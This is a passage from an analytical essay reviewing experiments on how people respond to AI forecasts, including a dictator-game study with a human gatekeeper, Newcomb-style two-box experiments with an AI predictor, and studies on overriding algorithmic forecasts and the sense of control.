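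Reactance could lead people to defy a forecast. Gorny and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which Hannah, Hannah and Wattie had people take a personality test and then choose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters told them that the test had predicted their remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. However, the experimenters were deceiving them about the predictions, and everyone received the same pay whether or not they defied them. In the dictator game, the predictions were real and people's choices involved real money.

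The 2024 paper offers a model of why people might defy a forecast even at a cost. It assumes that they like to believe they have free will. A person who gives away an amount x gets utility

U = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is her satisfaction from giving, αx is the cost of the money she gives up, p is the probability she assigns to choosing freely, and v(p) is the pleasure she takes in that belief. Without a forecast, her choice does not affect p, so she picks the amount x* that maximises u(x) − αx.

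Now suppose she sees a forecast of exactly x*. Giving x* is what a predictable person would do, so if she gives it, her belief in her own freedom weakens. If she gives something else, it strengthens. The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule:

p(free | choice) = p(choice | free) · p / [p(choice | free) · p + p(choice | not free) · (1 − p)]

Suppose she is 70% sure at first that she is free, and thinks a free person would match the forecast 40% of the time and an unfree person 80% of the time. If she matches the forecast, her confidence that she is free falls to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.24), or 54%. If she gives a different amount, it rises to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06), or 88%. She will give a different amount if being 88% sure rather than 54% sure matters more to her than giving the amount she prefers.

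The paper concludes that a person who values this belief will always depart from a correct forecast, which is too strong. Someone who would much rather keep everything may not want to give away even a small amount to strengthen the belief. The paper also claims that people with a stronger prior belief in their freedom depart further. But in the example above, a person who starts out 95% sure she is free ends up 90% sure if she complies and 98% sure if she defies, so she has little to gain from defying. Participants reported how firmly they believed in free will, but the regressions use their answers only as a control variable and so do not test whether believers react more strongly to a forecast.

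Gorny and colleagues derived two hypotheses. The first is that people who see a forecast will move away from it. The second is that they will do so less if a human has approved it, because the approval might ease their worries about their autonomy. The model makes no prediction about people who see no forecast, since they have nothing to defy.

### What the participants did

People who received no prediction sent 35.8% of their points on average. Those who received one directly from the AI sent 31.5%, and the gatekeeper group, including people whose expert had refused, sent 31.1%. The fall is worth about 9 pence. A t-test, which compares averages, gives p-values of 0.019 for the direct prediction and 0.010 for the gatekeeper group. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the treatment had no effect.) A rank test, which compares the order of the amounts, gives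 0.038 for both. This is reasonable evidence that the treatments lowered giving, but the two comparisons are not independent, because both use the same no-prediction group. If that group happened to contain a few unusually generous people, both estimated effects would be too large.

The table separates the people whose expert approved the tool from those whose expert refused.

| Group | Average share sent | Average deviation from predicted range (percentage points) | Prediction correct |
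|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% | −2.9 | 59% |
| Prediction directly from the AI | 31.5% | −4.3 | 63% |
| Expert approved, prediction shown | 31.7% | −4.2 | 64% |
| Expert refused, prediction withheld | 29.1% | −6.9 | 54% |

The software made a prediction for everyone, including people who never saw theirs, so the last two columns cover all four groups. The paper does not report the last column, but it does report average giving separately for people inside and outside their predicted range, and the number of people in each can be worked out from those figures.

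People who received the prediction directly sent almost the same share as people who received it with an expert's approval. The difference was not detectable, so the experiment did not support the second hypothesis. Approval may still matter, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is close to 4 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the whole effect of the prediction. Approval could have cancelled most of that effect, or almost doubled it, without the experiment reliably detecting the change.

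### Did people defy the forecast?

To test the first hypothesis, the researchers measured how far each person's gift lay from the nearest edge of the predicted range. They counted gifts below the range as negative, gifts above it as positive and gifts inside it as zero. The average was −2.9 without a visible prediction and −4.3 with one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.196 in the t-test and 0.977 in the rank test). Gorny and colleagues accept that seeing a prediction had no effect on this measure.

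The measure is also a poor test of defiance, because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. For example, two people might each be forecast to send 51 to 100 of their 200 points. If one sends nothing, a deviation of about −25 percentage points, and the other sends all 200, a deviation of +50, the average is +12.5. If the second person sends 100 instead, the average drops to −12.5, even though one more forecast is correct. A more negative average therefore means that people outside their range gave less, not that more people defied the forecast.

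The share of correct predictions is a more direct measure. Reactance should lower it among people who saw a forecast, but the forecast was right for 63% or 64% of them, compared with 59% of people who didn't see one. Although the difference is small enough to be chance, it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that AI forecasts may become "self-defying" prophecies.

Some of the drop in giving among people who saw a forecast occurred within the predicted range. Among people whose forecast proved right, those who had not seen it sent 46.8% on average, close to an even split, while those who got it directly from the AI sent 41.4%. A person who sends 80 points instead of 100 still fits a forecast of 51 to 100 points, so she is hardly giving less to assert her freedom. Perhaps seeing the forecast led her to think that giving less than half was normal, or drew her attention to lower numbers, which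 psychologists call anchoring.

Gorny and colleagues considered this explanation and found no significant differences between the groups in what people thought others would give (p = 0.229) or in which amounts they considered appropriate (p = 0.938). This counts against the idea that the forecast changed people's view of what is normal. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, which could affect a choice without changing either belief. Another result fits poorly with defiance. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much the forecast had influenced them, or would have influenced them had they seen one. For each additional point of reported influence, people's shortfall below their range was 1.7 percentage points smaller. Some people may even conform to what they think an AI has predicted, as in the two-box experiment described in the next section.

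The paper reports separate regressions for the 460 people who stayed within their predicted range and the 294 who did not, and the effect of predictions is clearest in the first group. But comparing only people whose forecasts proved right can mislead, because whether a person stays within her range depends on her choice, which the forecast may have influenced. Suppose 60 people would stay in range, half sending 50% and half sending 30%, for an average of 40%. If a forecast annoys ten of those sending 50% so much that they send nothing, the remaining 50 average 38%, although none of them has changed her mind. The experimenters assigned treatments at random but could not randomize who stayed in range, so the drop from 46.8% to 41.4% might partly reflect who stayed. This weakens the anchoring explanation as much as any other.

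The best evidence for reactance comes from a questionnaire in which participants, after the game, rated statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". Among the 346 people who scored above the median, a direct forecast lowered the average deviation by 3.6 percentage points and an approved forecast by 4.5, both statistically significant. Among the other 408, neither forecast had a significant effect. The claim requires the effects to differ between the two groups, which the paper does not test. Its coefficients and standard errors imply a p-value for that difference of about 0.09 for direct forecasts and 0.01 for approved ones.

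So there may well be some truth to this explanation, but the analysis was exploratory, and people filled in the questionnaire after the treatment, which could have affected their answers. The analysis also uses the same signed measure, so it shows that people who dislike being told what to do gave less when they saw a forecast, mostly by going further below their range. Whether they did this to prove they were free is a matter of interpretation.

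Gorny and colleagues think that the true effects are larger than those they measured, partly because nearly four in ten forecasts were wrong. To illustrate this, they repeatedly drew a random 61.7% of the people who had seen a forecast and estimated the effect again. Some draws gave a drop of around 10 percentage points. But a random draw contains about the same mix of right and wrong forecasts as the full sample, so the spread of results shows how uncertain the estimates are and is little guide to what a more accurate tool would do. More precise forecasts might provoke stronger reactions, as the researchers suggest, but testing that would take another experiment.

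### When the expert refused

People who saw no forecast because the expert had refused to show it sent the least, 29.1%, but the gap between them and people whose expert had approved showing it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.375 in the t-test and 0.558 in the rank test). This weakens the paper's most surprising claim, reported in the abstract, that people whose expert had refused reduced their giving the most.

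The evidence is somewhat better for the distance from the predicted range. People whose expert had refused were on average 4.1 percentage points further below the range than people in the no-prediction group. This difference is statistically significant in a t-test (p = 0.025) but not in a rank test (p = 0.112). The researchers had chosen rank tests for their main analysis because the data mostly did not follow the bell curve that t-tests assume, and they added t-tests for completeness. The comparison was also not one of their two hypotheses. But the effect remains statistically significant, at 3.4 to 4.7 points, in regressions that control for demographics and attitudes.

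The two tests can disagree because few people were involved. The regression coefficients imply that the expert's refusal applied to about 26% of the gatekeeper group, or roughly 65 people if the three main groups were about the same size. A person with a middle-range forecast who sends nothing has a deviation of about −25 points, so ten more such people among the 65 would account for the whole effect. One expert in three refused, so the refusals should have affected about a third of the group, or 83 people. The paper does not explain the shortfall. If some participants quit after reading that the expert had refused, those who remained would no longer be a random sample.

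Measuring the effect of the expert's decision requires comparing the people who saw the forecast with those who were refused it. Their deviations differ by 2.7 points (p = 0.109 and 0.086). This difference is significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the four regressions, although the paper's text describes it as statistically significant in three. An experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in giving as small as the one observed here.

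Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. The paper's model cannot explain it, because these participants had no forecast to defy. Gorny and colleagues suggest reciprocity, meaning that people reward kindness and punish unkindness. But the participants could not punish the expert who had refused them and could only take money from an uninvolved stranger. Reciprocity is still possible, because people do sometimes take out their annoyance on bystanders. The participants may also have disliked reading about a tool at length and then hearing that it was not good enough to use.

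The experiment also cannot show whether it mattered that a human withheld the forecast. Testing this would require another group who read the same introduction and then learned that a computer, a technical fault or a coin toss had kept the forecast from them. If they also gave less, the cause would be disappointment rather than human oversight.

Gorny and colleagues have yet to publish the paper in a journal. They posted it to an online repository in May 2024, and the record shows no later revision. In June 2026 Gorny's website listed it as under review, with a shorter abstract that repeats the claim about the overseer. The publication list on Christina Strobel's page at the Hamburg University of Technology did not include it. They announce in it a follow-up comparing predictions from an AI with predictions from a human, and Gorny's site lists a joint project with Strobel, under the same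 main title, as still gathering data.

### How far the gatekeeper resembles a legal overseer

The "human experts" were three members of the public. In June 2023 the researchers recruited twelve people on Prolific, half of whom failed the comprehension questions and had to leave. The other six tried out the tool and decided whether participants in the later experiment should have it. Three of them counted as experts under the researchers' definition because they used ChatGPT every week. These three were paid £2.50 regardless of their decision, and two of them voted to provide the tool.

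This does not spoil the measurement of how participants reacted, because they learned nothing about the expert beyond a standard sentence. It does limit what the experiment can show about oversight. Each gatekeeper made a single decision about the whole tool before any participant arrived. The paper describes this arrangement as a hierarchy in which one person controls another's access to the tool, and acknowledges that this is not the usual meaning of a human in the loop.

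The gatekeepers could only approve or refuse the tool as a whole, whereas the overseer in Article 14 can override individual outputs. If blocking a wrong forecast counts as a correction and blocking a right one as a wrongful override, the gatekeeper who refused had a rate of 100% for both, and the two who approved had rates of zero. Their power was closer to the power, also granted by Article 14, to decide not to use a system at all. It also resembles the prior approval that Green wants agencies to obtain, though he would ask for evidence and public consent, and these gatekeepers decided after trying the tool for a few minutes.

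It is also hard to identify any harm for the gatekeepers to prevent. A dictator game has no right amount to send. The two players split a fixed 200 points, so when the giver is less generous, the stranger is a few pence worse off and the giver is better off by the same amount. The experiment measured a change in behaviour, and nothing in it corresponds to the risks that overseers are meant to reduce under the Act.

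The experiment does address how people respond when they learn that a human has approved what an AI tells them. The researchers asked 634 of the participants how far they saw the prediction as advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.4 among those who received the prediction directly and 2.8 among those who received it with an expert's approval. Gorny and colleagues infer that the approval made the prediction seem more like a recommendation, and that some people, especially those low in reactance, then followed it. The giving figures show no sign of this, but if it happens elsewhere, it could do harm. A patient who reads that DocBot expects her to stop taking her tablets, and that her doctor approved the message, might conclude that her doctor doesn't mind if she stops.

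An experiment closer to the law would have gatekeepers review one forecast at a time, with some information about the person, and let them block or correct it. The forecasts would need to vary, and following a wrong one would have to leave someone worse off. Researchers could then calculate the gatekeepers' correction and wrongful override rates. They could also randomise whether people find out that a gatekeeper stepped in. If people do react badly to a refusal, a hospital might avoid the problem by not announcing it, but it would then be hiding the forecast's existence from its patients.

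## The two-box experiment: giving up money because an AI has predicted the choice

A forecast can influence people who never see it, as long as they know that it exists and that something depends on it. Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado studied this in four experiments, reported in 2026, with 1,305 participants recruited through Prolific. They registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

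In three of the four, participants chose whether to open two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if a predictor had indicated that the participant would open only Box B, and nothing if it had indicated that she would open both. The prediction came first, so her choice could not affect what was in Box B.

| | Predictor expected B alone | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
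| She opens B alone | $3 | $0 |
| She opens both | $4 | $1 |

Opening both boxes pays a dollar more in either column, but more than 40% of the people who believed an AI had made the prediction left the dollar in Box A.

### Newcomb's problem

The game is a lower-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised in 1960. The usual amounts are $1,000 in the first box and $1 million in the second. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), co-written by a colleague of his, reports that Newcomb would have taken only the second box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first published the problem in 1969, found that people split almost evenly and that many on each side thought the other side silly.

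*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) summarizes two ways of reasoning that Nozick described. Evidential reasoning treats a person's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is usually right, someone who takes both boxes will probably find the second one empty, and someone who takes only the second will probably find it full. Causal reasoning considers only what the choice can cause, and leaving the first box behind can't put money in the second, because its contents are already fixed.

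The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal reasoning, accepts that learning one had taken a single box would be good news, since people who do so are probably rich, but he denies that this is a reason to do it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 31% favoured one box and 40% favoured two.

The two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices only if the person can still deliberate after the boxes have been filled. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explains that earlier deliberation might influence the prediction, in which case even causal reasoning could favour taking one box. This matters for Naito and Shirado's design because participants learned the rules before the AI appeared to examine them. A participant could have resolved to take one box during this apparent examination, hoping the AI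 would detect it.

### How many people left the dollar

The first study had 200 participants. Half saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their mouse cursor, and half saw a spinning wheel that picked at random. Both groups moved the cursor over the picture until a progress bar filled, then chose. In the robot group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group.

The second study, with 601 participants, removed the robot's face and varied how much contact people had with the predictor. Some first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in luck, and how they would feel after losing a gamble. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted" and to finish by claiming that it knew what they would do, without saying what. Others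 went straight from the instructions to the boxes. Half of the people with a random device watched ten practice draws first.

After the conversation, 42% of people took Box B alone, compared with 45% without it, so the chatbot's questions had no detectable effect. It is therefore unlikely that people were mainly trying to impress the AI while it examined them. In both random groups, 15% took Box B alone.

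Naito and Shirado combined the two studies and found that an AI predictor multiplied the odds of taking Box B alone by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The share of people who did so was 43% with the AI predictor and 18% without it, or about 2.4 times as large. The odds ratio is higher because odds are the number who do something divided by the number who don't.

The interval is too narrow because the analysis assumes that the true effect was the same in both studies. The odds ratio was about 2.0 in the first study and 4.3 in the second, and chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty. An analysis that lets the true effect vary gives an odds ratio of roughly 3.0, with an interval from about 1.4 to 6.3. The AI fairly clearly made people more likely to leave the dollar, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

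Naito and Shirado overcount when they describe the 43% as people who treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. Some people take Box B alone even when a wheel has filled it, perhaps because they misunderstood the game or had a hunch, and some of those facing the AI presumably did the same. The difference between the groups is a better estimate of how many people's choices the AI changed. It was 15 in every 100 people in the first study and 28 in the second.

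The paper also estimates that taking Box B alone reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, based on two hypothetical cases. If the AI always predicts B alone, everyone could get $4 by taking both boxes, but 43% of people get $3 instead, an average loss of 10.7%. If it always predicts both, everyone could get $1, but 43% get nothing, an average loss of 42.9%. The average loss is 43 cents per person in either case.

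### When Box B alone is worth more

Suppose a participant believes that the AI predicts correctly with probability p, whichever choice she makes. On evidential reasoning, if she takes Box B alone, it contains $3 with probability p, so this choice is worth

3p

If she takes both, she has the dollar from Box A, and Box B contains $3 only if the AI was wrong. This is worth

1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking Box B alone is better if 3p > 4 − 3p, that is, if p is greater than 2/3. Under causal reasoning, her choice does not affect what is in Box B. If q is the probability that Box B is full, she gets 3q on average from taking it alone and 1 + 3q from taking both, so taking both is worth a dollar more however accurate the AI is.

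The evidential threshold is unusually high here because Box B holds only three times as much as Box A. With $1,000 in Box A and $1 million in Box B, the threshold would be just 50.05% accuracy. Naito and Shirado chose smaller amounts so they could pay people real money and the guaranteed dollar would still matter.

After choosing but before seeing the result, participants in the second study imagined playing 100 times afresh and estimated how often the AI would have predicted the choice they had made. The average estimate was about 62%. At that accuracy, the expected payout is $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes, so a participant with typical confidence in the AI should have taken both, even on evidential reasoning.

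The average belief about the AI's accuracy doesn't show whether the people who took Box B alone were reasoning evidentially. Suppose 45 people in 100 think the AI is right 80% of the time and the other 55 think it is right 47% of the time. The average is 62%, and if everyone reasons evidentially, 45 people take Box B alone. If instead all 100 think the AI is right 62% of the time, nobody who takes Box B alone is following the evidential calculation. Telling these cases apart requires comparing each person's belief with their own choice.

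Even that comparison has problems. The question covered only the choice the person had made, but the calculation also depends on how accurate she thinks the AI would have been had she chosen differently. If she thinks it correctly predicts 90% of people who take one box and 50% of those who take both, Box B alone is worth $2.70 on average and both boxes $2.50. People also gave their estimates after choosing, so someone who had just given up a dollar may have raised hers to justify it.

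Naito and Shirado did use individual beliefs when they fitted four statistical models to the choices in the second study. The models assumed that people chose at random, reasoned causally, reasoned evidentially, or used a mixture. Random choice scored 830 on a measure of prediction error, where lower is better, compared with 729 for causal reasoning, 716 for evidential reasoning and 713 for the mixture. In the latest version of their paper, they take this as support for the mixture.

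This is weak evidence about how people reasoned. The causal model gives everyone the same chance of taking Box B alone, whether they faced the AI or the wheel, so it was bound to fit badly once the two groups behaved differently. The mixture model fits barely better than the evidential one. A model that assigned each group its own rate, with no theory of reasoning, would score roughly 670, so even the best of the four fails to account for most of the difference between the groups. The mixture model puts the weight of evidential reasoning at 68% with the AI and 44% with the wheel, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference between these estimates is not decisive.

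### Do people think they can change the past?

People who take only one box may have a vague sense that their choice helps to fill it. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky call this quasi-magical thinking: people act as if they held a magical belief that they would not endorse if asked. In their version of the problem, a computer program predicted each participant's choice from a database of earlier choices, and 65% of the 40 participants took one box.

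*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two further experiments. A game-show host offers the participant $1,000, and a machine has already put $1 million in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment 85% refused the $1,000, compared with 34% in the second. The second experiment's description added that the machine had gathered its information before the show. Its participants also had to answer questions about four outcomes instead of two, which drew attention to what would happen if the machine was wrong. The researchers suspect that people tacitly assume a cause wherever they see a very strong correlation, and that thinking about wrong predictions weakens this assumption.

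They cannot be sure which change mattered, because they also recruited from different websites and excluded about 70% of participants in each experiment for failing checks or following instructions badly. But the size of the drop is a reason not to treat Naito and Shirado's 43% as a stable fact about human nature. The comparison between the AI and the wheel is more reliable, provided both groups had equally clear instructions.

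The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that even on causal reasoning, one-boxing makes sense for a person who slightly suspects that her choice determines what is in Box B. With the traditional amounts, she need only think there is more than a 0.1% chance of this. With $1 and $3, the chance must exceed one third, because taking Box B alone gains her $2 if she does control the contents and costs her $1 if she doesn't. A slight suspicion could therefore explain one-boxing in the classic problem but not in this one, unless people follow a hunch without calculating.

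A participant might also reach one third without believing in magic, because on a website she could not check that the software had filled Box B before she clicked. If she suspected that it waited for her choice, taking only Box B was a reasonable precaution. People may suspect this more of an AI than of a wheel. If so, the researchers measured distrust of the experiment as well as belief in the AI's foresight.

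### Would a human predictor do as well?

The first two studies cannot show whether AI has a special influence, because they compared it only with a device that could not predict anything. The third study compared AI with human experts. Each of 303 participants read three stories, one with an AI predictor, one with a human predictor and one with no predictor, and said what they would do in each.

In one story, the participant has finished her interviews with a company she likes. The company makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere, and it has already decided whether to make her one. A second, equally attractive company then invites her to an interview. Declining corresponds to taking Box B alone, because it gives up a chance at another job and cannot affect the first company's decision. The other stories involve a free data coupon from a phone company and a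 low-paid task on a freelancing website.

Both kinds of predictor made people more likely to give up the sure benefit, and human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI. The effect therefore seems to depend on a credible prediction, not on deference to AI in particular. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the stories were less exact than the boxes. For example, the phone company predicted whether someone was a light user of data in general, not directly whether she would claim the coupon.

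The word "AI" may also affect how people decide for reasons unrelated to prediction. According to *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people think reason drives AI and emotion drives humans. A BlueSky Education press release about that research, *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds*, describes an experiment in which participants could accept 10 cents out of a dollar or leave both sides with nothing. They accepted more often when they believed that an AI had made the offer. This is the opposite of the two-box game, where the AI label made people leave money behind. Adding a group who were told that an AI had filled Box B at random would show how much of the effect comes from the label alone.

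### Five rounds with a predictor that fails

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the contents of Box B after each. The software always predicted B alone for half of them and both boxes for the rest. The effect was still detectable after repeated wrong predictions, but it weakened when those predictions cost people money.

In one group, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. Anyone in this group who took Box B alone found it empty, so she lost the dollar and saw that the AI was wrong. According to the researchers' regression, a typical member of this group had about a 59% chance of taking Box B alone in the first round and 30% in the fifth. In the other group, the chance stayed at a little under 50%. People in that group who took Box B alone received $3 each time and the AI appeared to be right, so they had little reason to change.

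The 30% is higher than the 15% or 26% who took Box B alone with a random device in the earlier studies. But those people played only once, and the fourth study had no random device for comparison. Playing repeatedly also gives people a causal reason to take only Box B. A participant who thought that the AI learned from her earlier choices might give up a dollar now so that it would put $3 in Box B next time. This would make sense in the first round but not in the last, since no round follows it.

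### What the experiment shows about agency

Naito and Shirado suggest that AI predictions may narrow the futures that people consider. Their participants were free to take either option. In the first and fourth studies, the software applied a fixed rule to everyone in a group instead of forecasting each person's choice. The researchers therefore found an effect of believing in a prediction, and that effect does not depend on whether AI can predict such choices.

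The researchers did not directly measure participants' sense of control, which some experiments in the next section do measure. The closest measure was a questionnaire on belief in determinism, which people in the second study completed after the game, but someone can believe that every event has a cause and still feel fully in charge of their decisions.

Some participants who took only Box B may even have felt more in control than they were. If a participant thought that taking only Box B would help to fill it, she believed she could influence something already settled. Another may have felt that the AI had figured her out and that resistance was useless. Both would make the same choice and lose the same dollar, so we can't distinguish them by counting choices.

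Belief in a prediction can also affect whether it comes true. In the first study, the software predicted that everyone in the AI group would take Box B alone, and it was right about 41% of them. The same prediction would have been right about only 26% of the people with the wheel. Belief in the predictor made the prediction partly self-fulfilling, which raised the accuracy of a worthless predictor. A prediction that everyone would take both boxes would have fallen in accuracy from 74% to 59%.

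A real employer could be misled in the same way. Suppose it hires only candidates who its software predicts will not interview elsewhere, and candidates know this. Some will turn down other interviews, hoping they are the kind of person the software selects. The employer's records will then show that the software predicts loyalty well, even though some candidates were loyal only because they believed in it. Those candidates lose the chance of a second offer, and checking the software's accuracy would not reveal that loss.

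### Why people might conform here and resist elsewhere

In the dictator game, people who saw an AI's forecast gave less, though the evidence that reactance caused this was weak. In the two-box game, people moved towards the choice that a favourable prediction required. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in ways that could easily reverse the effect.

Participants could see the forecast in the dictator game but not the prediction in the two-box game, so in the two-box game they could not tell which choice would defy the prediction.

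Second, in the two-box game, Box B was full only if the AI had predicted that the person would take it alone, so people had a reason to want that prediction. In the dictator game, the prediction did not affect anyone's pay. The choices also differed, since generosity towards a stranger raises questions of fairness that choosing between boxes does not.

An experiment could separately vary whether participants see the prediction and how much they are paid. If a participant sees that the AI predicted she would open only Box B, she knows that it contains $3 and that she can get $4 by opening both boxes. She might then defy the prediction only for the extra dollar. To separate greed from defiance, the researchers would need another group that sees the prediction but earns nothing extra by going against it.

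### Control that exists on paper

Suppose a hospital uses DocBot to predict which patients will rely on its rehabilitation programme and which will look for help elsewhere. Last week, the hospital reserved its few places for patients predicted to rely on the programme. A patient who doesn't yet know whether she has a place learns that a local charity offers a free exercise class. Joining the class can't change last week's decision, but she stays away because joining seems like something a patient without a place would do. She still had every option listed on the hospital's consent form, but she missed the class and gained nothing by it.

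An inspector would have to conclude that she was free to join the class. To find the harm, he would have to compare patients who know about the forecast with similar patients who don't. If those who know joined less often, the forecast would be changing behaviour without removing anyone's options. The hospital could try telling patients plainly that the places are final and what they would have in each case, with or without the class. The game-show experiments suggest that spelling out the outcomes might help, but the hospital would need to test this on its own patients.

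The same could happen to an overseer. If a doctor believes that the hospital has already settled next year's promotions using an AI's forecast of which doctors will override DocBot, she may hesitate to override it, although doing so can no longer affect her promotion. If she does hesitate, she lets more wrong plans through and the correction rate falls, even though she has the same authority and still knows which plans are wrong. Naito and Shirado did not test overseers. Their participants were deciding about a dollar of their own, and a doctor who sees a dangerous dose has a much stronger reason to act. Researchers can learn whether she would act anyway only by giving doctors plans with known errors and telling some of them, at random, about such a forecast.

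## What the power to overrule an algorithm changes: sense of control, use, accuracy and blame

Many people will not rely on an algorithm they cannot correct, so the power to overrule it can change their behaviour even before they use that power. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested how much of this power people need before they will rely on an algorithm. The same researchers had found earlier that most people would leave forecasts to an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. After that, many preferred human forecasts, even if they had seen the algorithm do better.

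### A little control is enough

Participants had to forecast how real American high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile, for example, did better than 70% of those who took it. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and how many of their friends were not going to college. They could also use a statistical model based on the same nine facts and on data from thousands of students. They all learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

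The first study had 288 participants, most of whom chose between using their own forecasts and using the model's. When choosing the model meant accepting its forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose it. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. With a limit of 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and chance could easily explain the differences between those three groups. Even 2 percentiles is small compared with the average error of 17.5, and people with that limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

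People's willingness to use a system is therefore a poor guide to how much control they have over it. A doctor who may change DocBot's doses by up to 2% might be much happier to use it, but she could not correct a dose ten times too high. A supplier who wants to win over reluctant doctors could give them some control, but not enough to prevent a serious error.

People want to adjust other people's forecasts as well as an algorithm's. In a supplementary study, being able to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

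In both main studies, the groups who could adjust the model made smaller errors than the group who could not. This shows that people did better when they used the model more. The third study tested whether their adjustments improved the forecasts by comparing them with the model alone. Its 818 participants were randomly assigned to submit the model's first ten forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to adjust them freely. Free adjustment made the errors significantly larger than the model's own, while people with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model. So the power to adjust made forecasts more accurate by getting people to use a model they would otherwise have ignored, and there is no sign that their adjustments improved on the model's forecasts.

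The third study also suggests that having control can make people more willing to give it up. Before a second set of ten forecasts, participants could choose a new method. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Dietvorst and colleagues think adjusting a model may improve people's opinion of it. A simpler explanation they also mention is that people who had only submitted the model's forecasts had received no feedback on their own forecasting, so they had less reason to doubt their own ability.

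### What people did with unlimited control

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same task and model to test oversight more directly. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, made forecasts for 20 American students. Before each block of five, participants chose to receive forecasts from either the model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two were almost equally accurate because the researchers had selected human forecasts within 2 percentiles of the model's for each student.

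The experimenters randomly assigned 108 people to a group that had to submit the forecasts they received without changes, and 184 to a group that could change them as much as they liked. The first group chose the algorithm's forecasts over a stranger's 66% of the time, and being able to change the forecasts raised this by 7 percentage points. Even the first group showed no aversion to the algorithm, perhaps because the alternative wasn't their own judgement. People tend to give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion, so a choice between two advisers removes one reason for rejecting the algorithm.

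But forecasts were slightly less accurate when people could adjust them. The average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when people had to submit the forecasts unchanged (p = 0.04). The two sources gave nearly identical forecasts, so 17.4 is practically the error of the algorithm alone, and the difference shows the effect of people's adjustments. The increase in error is only about 3%, and a p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence, but nothing suggests that people improved the forecasts.

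Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, and they were about equally likely to change the algorithm's and the human's. When they made a change, they adjusted the human's forecasts by about 0.9 percentiles more than the algorithm's, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as a sign of automation bias.

An overseer who slightly worsens average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova looked at the quarter of forecasts with the largest errors, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

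However, the participants had little chance of succeeding because they saw only the nine facts that the model had already used. If a student with a promising profile slept badly and did terribly on the test, the participants couldn't see that. A good model makes most of its large errors on students like this, whose results do not fit their profiles. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the participants had causal power but almost no epistemic access. A doctor who talks to a patient may learn something that isn't in DocBot's data. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments sometimes improve forecasts when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

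The result on large errors also depends on very few students. Every participant saw the same 20 profiles, so the worst quarter of the forecasts covered only about five students. With 184 participants, the experiment measures precisely how people handled those five forecasts, but five other students might have given a different result. For example, participants were less likely to change very high or very low forecasts. If several of the worst forecasts happened to be extreme, people may have left them unchanged for that reason.

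Participants received no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment, so they could not learn which of their changes had made it worse. Sele and Chugunova withheld feedback because many real overseers do not find out quickly whether a decision was right. A bank, for example, may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

### Measuring the sense of control

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) measured how far people felt they had caused the result themselves, which neither of these teams did. At a French aerospace laboratory, 13 people with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft supervised a simulated one. Whenever another plane appeared on the flight path, the aircraft needed a new heading. The researchers varied how much of the work the autopilot did.

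| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button to start the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After each turn, participants estimated the time between the command and a message about whether it had worked. This measures the sense of control indirectly, because the gap between an action and its effect seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily than when they make the same movement involuntarily. Psychologists call this intentional binding. After every nine turns, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

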